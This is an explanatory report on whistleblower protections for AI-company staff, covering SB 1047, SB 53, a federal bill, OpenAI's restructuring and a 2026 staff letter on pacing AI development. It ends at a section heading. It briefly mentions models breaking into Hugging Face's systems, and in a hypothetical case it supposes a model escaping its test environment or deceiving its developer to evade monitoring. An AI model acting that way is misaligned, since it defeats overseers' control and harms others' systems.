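The size threshold also limited the protections. The bill would have helped with later, more powerful models, but probably not with the safety violation Daniel Kokotajlo said he witnessed in 2022, Microsoft's alleged test of an OpenAI model in India without approval. Kokotajlo told CalMatters that the bill would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. But the whistleblower provisions applied only to companies that had developed a covered model. Employees at those companies could report smaller models too, but the committee estimated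 that nobody had trained a covered model even by June 2024. The committee also thought it unlikely, though possible, that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

### Where the companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Google claimed it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they might be held responsible for what others did with the models.

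In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had taken the blame for the exit agreements, signed the letter. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He saw a role for states in narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

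Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many of its suggestions. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, called the decision tough and said California should probably pass the bill.

None of the major opponents campaigned against the whistleblower provisions. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them, even in lengthy letters to lawmakers, and Kwon's letter does not mention them. OpenAI said its policy already protected employees who raised issues with any government agency. If so, this part of the bill would have required little change at OpenAI, but it would still have mattered to staff because a company can rewrite its own policy.

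### Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter

William Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had both signed the right-to-warn letter, answered OpenAI a day later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had resigned because they lost trust in the company to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

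They mainly accused OpenAI of hypocrisy, because Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation, including in testimony to Congress, but his company opposed it when a legislature was about to pass some. They wrote that OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to most of what SB 1047 required. The main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises, and hold them accountable if they weren't.

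The letter also listed reasons to distrust OpenAI's promises, including the exit agreements, the alleged test in India, a security breach and the departure of prominent safety researchers. The two men linked each charge to a public source and revealed no secrets. They added their own judgement, as former employees, that these incidents had done no catastrophic harm only because truly dangerous systems did not exist yet.

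An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and repeated its case for federal rules, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. The reply has some merit, since a company can sincerely want national regulation and still object to a state's version, and Altman had addressed his best-known appeal to Congress. Saunders and Kokotajlo had anticipated this argument, writing that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it ever did, the federal law could override California's. A company that wanted binding rules soon would therefore lose little by accepting California's in the meantime, unless it thought they were bad. Kwon had said very little about which of the bill's safety duties were wrong.

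Their response to the threat that developers would leave California was stronger. They pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its offices to Texas. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left.

### The statement of 9 September

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom then had to decide whether to sign or veto the bill. On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of AI companies publicly urged him to sign it, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported. Some other reports gave the number as 113.

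Their statement was short and mild. The signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or hack into essential services, and called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. They accused nobody and made no threat, which probably helps explain why about nine times as many people signed as had signed the right-to-warn letter. The companies had also promised to do such testing, so employees could present their signatures as support for their employer's own policy.

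The signatories came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but their total number is a poor measure of how many defied an employer. Only those still working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta were publicly disagreeing with their employer. Current employees of Anthropic and xAI roughly agreed with their leaders, and former staff were not defying an employer by contradicting a company they had left.

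None of the three signatories Axios singled out was in that position. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023. Jan Leike, former co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, had moved to Anthropic. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner had already backed the bill. Their signatures still helped the campaign because Hinton was among the most respected scientists in the field and Leike had seen OpenAI's safety work from the inside. But it would be wrong to describe the statement as 120 employees rebelling against their companies.

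Some staff opposed the bill. *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom for a veto, lists 228 signatures, though at least four names appear twice. The signatories include Lukasz Kaiser, a researcher at OpenAI, three people from Meta and one from Google. These five declared employees are far fewer than the 120 who supported the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University. Most of the other signatories are founders, investors and academics.

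### The case for a veto

The petitioners feared most for open models. Their letter gives few reasons, but many signers added comments. Several small companies wrote that they depended on models that larger companies gave away. If the larger companies stopped for fear of liability, start-ups would suffer from a law that did not directly apply to them.

In a joint letter, eight industry and policy groups objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse (NetChoice, 2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because no one had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but it is a weak reason to wait when the harm is that severe. They also complained that whether the bill covered a model depended on the "average market price" of computing power, which companies would struggle to calculate because cloud providers negotiate individual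 discounts.

SB 1047 required AI developers to take reasonable care. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) exaggerated this requirement by comparing the bill to a law that would make the manufacturer of a powerful engine guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with it, and hold the manufacturer liable if someone did. But the coalition fairly asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the company can't rule out that a stranger will modify it to help make a weapon.

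The Assembly committee had found figures that made this problem look worse. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but OpenAI had indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. An outsider could therefore alter an open model with very little training, and the original developer would still have had duties for the altered copy. The committee's answer was to let officials adjust the computing thresholds later. That might have helped, but it left developers of open models unsure how much they would be responsible for.

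### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, chiefly because it singled out models by their size and cost. Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

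Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before regulating. His complaint about the bill's focus on model size resembles one in the Chamber of Commerce's letter, which called a threshold based on computing power both too broad and too narrow. But critics had been making that point for months, so the resemblance does not prove that the letter persuaded him.

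Newsom mentioned neither the staff letters nor the whistleblower provisions, and his reasons hardly apply to those provisions, which would have let an employee of a covered developer report a dangerous model of any size. But a California governor cannot veto only part of an ordinary bill, so the veto blocked these protections too. Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, includes his response and reports that more than 120 AI company employees supported the bill.

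The two letters written for SB 1047 therefore failed. They may have made the decision harder for Newsom, but nothing in his message suggests it. The September statement came too late to influence legislators. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote a week before the final votes, but the Senate had already approved an earlier version by 32 to 1, so the bill may not have needed their help in that chamber.

The right-to-warn letter had more visible influence, although its signatories addressed companies, not lawmakers. It reached the committee while members were still drafting, described a specific gap in the law, and came just after the exit agreements had shown why the gap mattered. The idea of protecting reports about dangers that break no law returned in narrower form in SB 53, which became law exactly a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

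### April 2025: former staff defend nonprofit control

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares and do charitable work, but would no longer control the business. Investors had made some of their funding conditional on a restructuring. Musk was already suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission.

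On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief in Musk's case. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Todor Markov and Rosie Campbell, and their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, who had also represented the right-to-warn signatories. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, so giving it up would violate that mission. They said OpenAI's leaders had told staff how much this control mattered and had used it to recruit people who cared about safety. They also pointed to the charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence. A company that answered to ordinary shareholders would find that promise very hard to keep.

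OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would remain. This did not address the twelve former employees' worry that the nonprofit would survive without any power over the company. The judge rejected their brief partly because it made factual claims, which a court normally hears from witnesses whom the other side can question. Those claims were the most useful thing the former employees had to offer. Campbell testified as such a witness at the trial a year later.

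Less than two weeks after the brief, around ten former employees joined Hinton, Stuart Russell and a group of legal scholars, economists and nonprofit leaders in an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. They addressed it to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Attorneys general have a duty to enforce a charity's purpose in court, which private citizens usually have no right to do.

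The signatories argued that a fair price would not make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because no amount of money for health or education projects would let it decide how OpenAI developed or released artificial general intelligence. They also listed protections the plan would remove, such as the limits on investors' profits and the directors' overriding duty to the mission. They wanted the attorneys general to demand answers from OpenAI and keep the nonprofit in charge.

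### The reversal and the October restructuring

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shares would replace the capped returns. Organisers of the open letter doubted that control would mean much if the nonprofit's only power was to choose directors, who would have to consider shareholders' interests as well as the mission.

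OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal after obtaining commitments from OpenAI. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. These terms partly addressed the organisers' objection, but the restructuring removed the profit caps, and the two boards began with nearly the same members.

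The former employees were one of several sources of pressure on OpenAI before its May decision, which came less than two weeks after their second appeal. Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan since 2024, and California's was also investigating. The judge in Musk's case had declined in March to block the conversion but had offered an early trial. A coalition of California charities had been campaigning against the plan for months. OpenAI said it decided after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with the two attorneys general, and did not mention its former staff.

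The attorneys general were probably decisive, because they could have sued to stop the conversion and OpenAI could not safely close the deal without their agreement. The former employees could not block it, and since they had already left, they could not threaten to quit as OpenAI's staff had in November 2023. But they could tell officials what the company had promised the people it hired, which made it harder for OpenAI to present nonprofit control as a technicality. That may well have strengthened the regulators' position, though both offices were examining the plan before any of the former employees wrote to them.

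## What companies and lawmakers have done about the demands since 2024

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic gave up most of the contracts that had kept former staff from criticising them, which met much of the right-to-warn letter's first principle. They conceded less on the other three principles, and they can withdraw any promises they made voluntarily. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to do some of what the signatories wanted. Members of Congress have proposed broader protection, but Congress has not passed it.

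### What the companies conceded

The first principle covered both criticism and money, and OpenAI conceded less on money. It promised in May 2024 not to cancel vested equity, but did not guarantee that critics could sell their shares in tender offers. Its staff still have reason to worry about being excluded, because the company was still private in November 2026. Anthropic's staff have less reason to worry now that their company is listed, because once any lockup ends they can sell on the exchange without an invitation from their employer.

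On the second principle, both companies had anonymous hotlines by mid-2024, but OpenAI's was internal, so no regulator or independent organisation received the reports.

The third principle, a culture of open criticism, is the hardest to check from outside. A written policy shows what a company permits, but staff learn more from what happens to colleagues who use it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which gave staff a new case to consider.

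OpenAI says its policy is to protect employees who go to a government agency, but this does not meet the fourth demand, which is to protect employees who tell the public after trying every other route.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend better rules. Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, Wiener's office stressed that the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

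The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Companies have trained more powerful models since then, so the law very probably covers more companies now. Developers must publish a report with each new model, but the report does not have to state how much computing power was used to train it, so staff who don't know the figure may not know whether the law protects them.

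All employees of these companies can safely report violations of the law, and SB 53 expanded what counts as a violation. A large developer must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about those risks, and each must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer that breaks its own plan now breaks the law, so section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports the breach to the authorities.

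This fixes the problem Jacob Hilton described in 2024, when an employee who saw OpenAI break its safety commitments could report it only to OpenAI. It also resembles what Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed. The main weakness is that companies write their own plans. A vague plan is difficult to violate, and a company can change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

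SB 53 gives much less protection to employees who want to report a danger when no one has broken the law. It protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thought a court might read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

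The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
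- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. A flaw that kills hundreds of people one at a time might also fall outside it. LawAI called the threshold of 50 deaths unprecedented and worried that it would deter people from reporting. Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but few engineers who find a flaw can estimate how many people it might kill.

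A covered employee may take the report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside experts. The company may not punish the employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's requirements for monthly updates to the person reporting and quarterly reports to the officers and directors who are not accused. Part of the second principle is now law, but SB 53 does not create the independent organisation that the signatories wanted. Employees may use the channel in "good faith", but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause. As LawAI pointed out, someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry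 could lose their anonymity, then their job, and have no claim under this part of the law.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Before the case is decided, a court can order the company to stop or undo the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law, and the court must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up. An employee who wins can recover damages and lawyers' fees. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking the rest of the law.

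A report may achieve little even if the law fully protects the employee who made it. LawAI noted that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and from 2027 must publish an anonymised annual summary of such reports.

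Lawmakers removed protections for contractors from SB 53 before it passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal among amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier SB 1047 would have protected both contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The removal was significant because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave.

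### What "substantial and specific danger" means

Congress gave federal employees the right to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" long before anyone applied the phrase to AI. The wording excludes trivial hazards and general unease. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, but Sayidali and colleagues emphasise that judges have not required an imminent catastrophe.

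An employee who wrote "our models are getting dangerous" would therefore fail the test, while one who wrote "this model gave working instructions for making a nerve agent in four of ten trials, and we release it on Monday" would have a good chance of passing. Many worries about AI fall between these examples, and decades of rulings on more familiar hazards will give an AI researcher only limited guidance.

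SB 53 uses almost the same words but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. A judge can therefore decide most cases on the 50-person threshold, without considering whether the danger is substantial.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has no such threshold. Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, gave a reason similar to that of the right-to-warn signatories. He said he had long worried about "how much more tech companies know" about the dangers of their products than regulators and researchers do (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, according to the National Whistleblower Center.

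The bill would protect employees who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. LawAI considered the protection for reports of danger the most important, because it would fill the largest gap in existing law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about foreign spies stealing model weights would probably have counted as a report of a security lapse if he sent it to directors with the power to act on it.

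| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Not passed |
| Employers | Developers of the largest models | Almost any business |
| People protected | Employees; for lawful dangers, only those responsible for safety-incident risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Lawful dangers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Any "substantial and specific danger" to which the response was inadequate |
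| Outside recipients | California's attorney general, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required of large developers | Not required |
| Main remedies | Early court order, damages, lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, lawyers' fees |

The federal bill would cover former employees and contractors. Contractors would gain the most, since SB 53 does not protect them. The bill would also prohibit retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which might help a former employee whom a company excluded from a tender offer for reporting a danger, though a court would have to decide.

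The federal bill would prevent any contract from waiving these rights or forcing an employee into arbitration before seeking relief. In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute, usually in a closed hearing, so the public and other staff may never learn what the employee alleged. OpenAI's old exit agreement contained an arbitration clause. SB 53 has no equivalent ban, and a state would struggle to impose one because federal law overrides most state limits on arbitration.

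Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures that Congress wrote for airline workers. If there was no final decision after 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long series of whistleblower laws that each cover a single industry, beginning with nuclear energy in 1978.

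These protections have not come to a vote. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, showed that the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. On 24 June, he and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Record (2026), it was one of more than 230 amendments submitted that day and "was ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had not rejected it and could take it up later. Sayidali and colleagues credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them.

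The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues judged Grassley's bill the strongest of the three proposals and called the draft a substantial step forward only "to an extent". Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that separate Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by late September. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz told them that any committee work would have to wait until after the November election.

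Congress has very little time left to pass these bills. Any that have not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The defence bill is the most likely to pass, and POGO (2026), a watchdog group in Washington, described it as "almost done". It will protect AI staff only if the final text includes the amendment.

### One flaw under two laws

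Suppose Elena, an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco, maintains the closed environment where the company tests unreleased models. She discovers a flaw that a model could use to reach the internet. No model has done so, and nobody has been harmed. Her manager agrees that the flaw is serious and adds an alarm that should go off if a model tries to leave, but postpones the repair until after the next release. Elena reports the flaw to California's attorney general and the US Department of Justice, and the company fires her.

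Under SB 53, she must first show that she is a covered employee. She probably is, because her job is to keep models contained. A colleague who found the same flaw while fixing the billing system probably would not be covered.

The size of the danger is harder to establish. Evading a developer's control is one of the three things on the law's list, but Elena also needs reasonable cause to believe that an escape might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. She knows that the model can get out, but not what it would do next. If tests had shown that it could break into hospital networks without help, she would have a good case. Without such evidence, the company could reply that the bug she found isn't a catastrophic risk.

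The company's own safety plan may offer her an easier route. If the company promised in it to repair serious containment flaws before any release, ignoring that promise would break the law, and any employee could report it, including the colleague from billing. A promise of only "appropriate containment measures" would help her far less. The flaw is not a critical safety incident either, because no one has been hurt. That might change if, outside a test designed to provoke deception, the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring and thereby greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. The company would then have had to report the incident even though no one was hurt.

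Under the federal bill, Elena's job title would not matter, and a contractor would have the same rights. She would not have to estimate how many people could be harmed, but she would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The company would cite its alarm as evidence that it had responded appropriately. If the flaw would also let an outsider copy the model's weights, she could avoid this argument by reporting a security lapse, which the bill would cover even if the public was not in danger and the company's response was adequate.

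The remedies also differ. SB 53 would let her immediately ask a court for an order that might restore her job while the case continued. Under the federal bill, she might have to wait 180 days for the Labor Department before she could sue, but she could win more money. If she earned $300,000 a year and won after eighteen months, her back pay of $450,000 would double to $900,000, plus interest. If she was also due $500,000 of equity a year, she would have missed $750,000 of it, which she might not recover. Neither measure would protect her if she gave the story to a newspaper.

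### New York and the European Union

New York's whistleblower law would protect Elena more fully if she worked there. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers current and former employees in every industry, as well as independent contractors. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger, and LawAI noted that significant harm to a single person is enough. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious dangers. The law is of little use to staff in California, where much of the industry is based.

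The European Union comes closest to the fourth principle. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public if the authorities did not act appropriately in time on their reports, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. It covers employees, contractors, and whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which LawAI considered a weakness because both partners in a San Francisco Bay Area couple often work in AI.

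The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in particular fields. It covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous online channel for reports in November 2025. The directive does not cover dangers that break no rule, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can often report an ignored risk as a breach. The protection depends on the national laws that implement the directive, and it mainly helps staff who work in Europe.

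### What advocates want changed

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support Grassley's bill but propose amendments to it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", for which they found no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

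The phrase has a sensible purpose, since an employee has less reason to alert the government to a danger the company is already handling well. The bill also eases the burden on employees by protecting anyone who "reasonably believes" there has been a failure. But Elena would still have to predict what a judge would think of her company's alarm. Removing the phrase would make her position clearer, and officials could still take no action if they decided the alarm was good enough.

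The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators. AI companies let independent organisations test unreleased models, often without paying them. Researchers at these organisations may see a company publish only the flattering results, but they do not work for that company, and the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees who report fraud at listed companies. The Labor Department read it narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later had to amend the law.

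Several other proposals by Gitau and colleagues address pressures common at AI companies. The bill does not mention immigration status, though an employee on a work visa who loses a job may also have to leave the country. It does not explicitly cover equity, and courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover unvested shares. It cancels contracts that waive its protections, but Gitau and colleagues also want an explicit ban on discouraging reports, modelled on the securities rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in 2024.

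They would also have courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would have helped the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections, if the law had covered those objections. They propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, so a company with revenue of $5 billion could pay $50 million, five thousand times California's maximum. Finally, they would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would put the fourth principle into law, which neither California nor Congress has come close to doing.

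Until Congress acts, federal law protects AI employees mainly when the danger they report is also a financial matter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. Anthropic's staff may have gained some protection when the company went public. If Anthropic misled investors about a dangerous model, the law might protect an employee who reported the deception, but it would not cover a report about the danger alone.

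### The case against wider protection

The risk of losing trade secrets is a weak objection to protecting confidential reports to officials, though companies reasonably fear it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who took model weights to a competitor. California also exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports on. The objection is stronger against protecting public disclosure, because nobody can make a secret confidential again after it is published.

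National security is a better reason for concern about the federal bill as written. An employee could take a report to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices vary greatly in their ability to protect technical secrets. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it should not excuse giving classified information to someone with no right to see it. But much of what could help a hostile government, such as the details of Elena's flaw, may not be classified. The bill lacks instructions like California's for handling reports. Congress could add some, or direct the most sensitive details to an office that can protect them, without protecting fewer people.

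Wider protection would also produce more mistaken reports. A contractor who sees one alarming test may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. This is the best argument for SB 53's restriction to covered employees. LawAI acknowledged that the people responsible for handling these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. The federal bill would also protect reports about many kinds of business, such as one that used AI to cheat its workers of overtime, so officials might receive warnings about frontier models along with many unrelated complaints.

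An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a weak report of danger mainly for self-protection, and a 90-day presumption would give that employee an advantage in court. The employee would still need a reasonable belief in the danger, and a company with records of the poor work could rebut the presumption.

The harm from a mistaken report depends heavily on who receives it. If Elena reports a flaw to an official and is wrong, the official spends some time finding out and the company has to answer questions. If she reports it to a newspaper, the company may lose customers over a danger that never existed. The risk of mistakes is therefore a good reason to require employees to try a confidential channel before they go public, but not to deny them protection when they use it.

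## July 2026: over a thousand staff ask for the means to slow AI development

Staff don't need whistleblower protection to sign a letter that reveals nothing confidential, and in 2026 employees of competing AI companies signed two large ones together. In February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed the limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models. US officials wanted Anthropic to drop those limits, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories accused the officials of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that a rival would give in. They argued that this could work only while staff didn't know one another's views, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. The signatories couldn't force either company to refuse,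 but they could show its leaders that staff at the other company objected too.

### The argument and the request

On 28 July a much larger group published a similar statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), about the speed of AI development. It consists of two short paragraphs of argument and a one-sentence request. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

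The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The signatories saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need to buy time to deal with new dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down together.

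Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies both think that a three-month delay would make their next models safer. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, it loses customers and researchers to the other, and the public is hardly safer because the other company releases its model anyway. Each company therefore does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both waited. Promising to wait does not solve the problem unless each can check that the other is keeping its promise. Experts cited in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) say this is why the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that make a slowdown verifiable.

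The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means controlling the speed of AI development across companies and countries, which may include slowing it. The signatories included Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who reportedly coined the term. "We need to have a real slowdown option," she said. OpenAI dismissed her in October.

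The July signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Some headlines missed this distinction, including ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Dean Ball, who had once proposed whistleblower rules with Daniel Kokotajlo and now worked at OpenAI, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had a temporary slowdown in mind. They expected progress during that slowdown to still be much faster than in the summer of 2026.

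Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, gave the fullest case for building the tools early. She called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. But she argued that a badly designed version could do more harm than good, and that nobody could safely invent a good one during a crisis. An opponent of slowing down could reasonably reply that a government with the means to slow development is more likely to do so. Song answered that a decision to slow down would require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus, though the statement guarantees neither.

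### What the tools might be

The signatories did not describe the tools, and one of them, Lauren Deason of Meta, commented that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing meant. Others soon made suggestions. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to research showing that someone with enough information about how a model ran can reproduce its internal calculations exactly. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of a company's work to check that its computers had been doing what the company had declared. Mowshowitz also discussed comments by Tim Fist, who wanted to begin with less ambitious steps, such as giving the government more expertise, requiring more openness from companies, and enforcing export controls on chips.

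The research group AI Futures Project set out several ways to pace American companies, including making each company devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety and requiring a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before development continues. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested using the Defense Production Act, a US law that can exempt agreements between companies from antitrust rules. Under his plan, which left the problem of China for later, the companies would share safety practices, pay for an independent body to test their models, and agree on a procedure for delaying development together.

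These proposals would slow companies to very different degrees. A company could meet a fixed minimum for safety research and still speed up if its total computing power grew fast enough. A safety case requirement could stop a company altogether if it couldn't argue convincingly that its systems are safe. Someone who signed in July might favour either policy, or neither.

### Who signed

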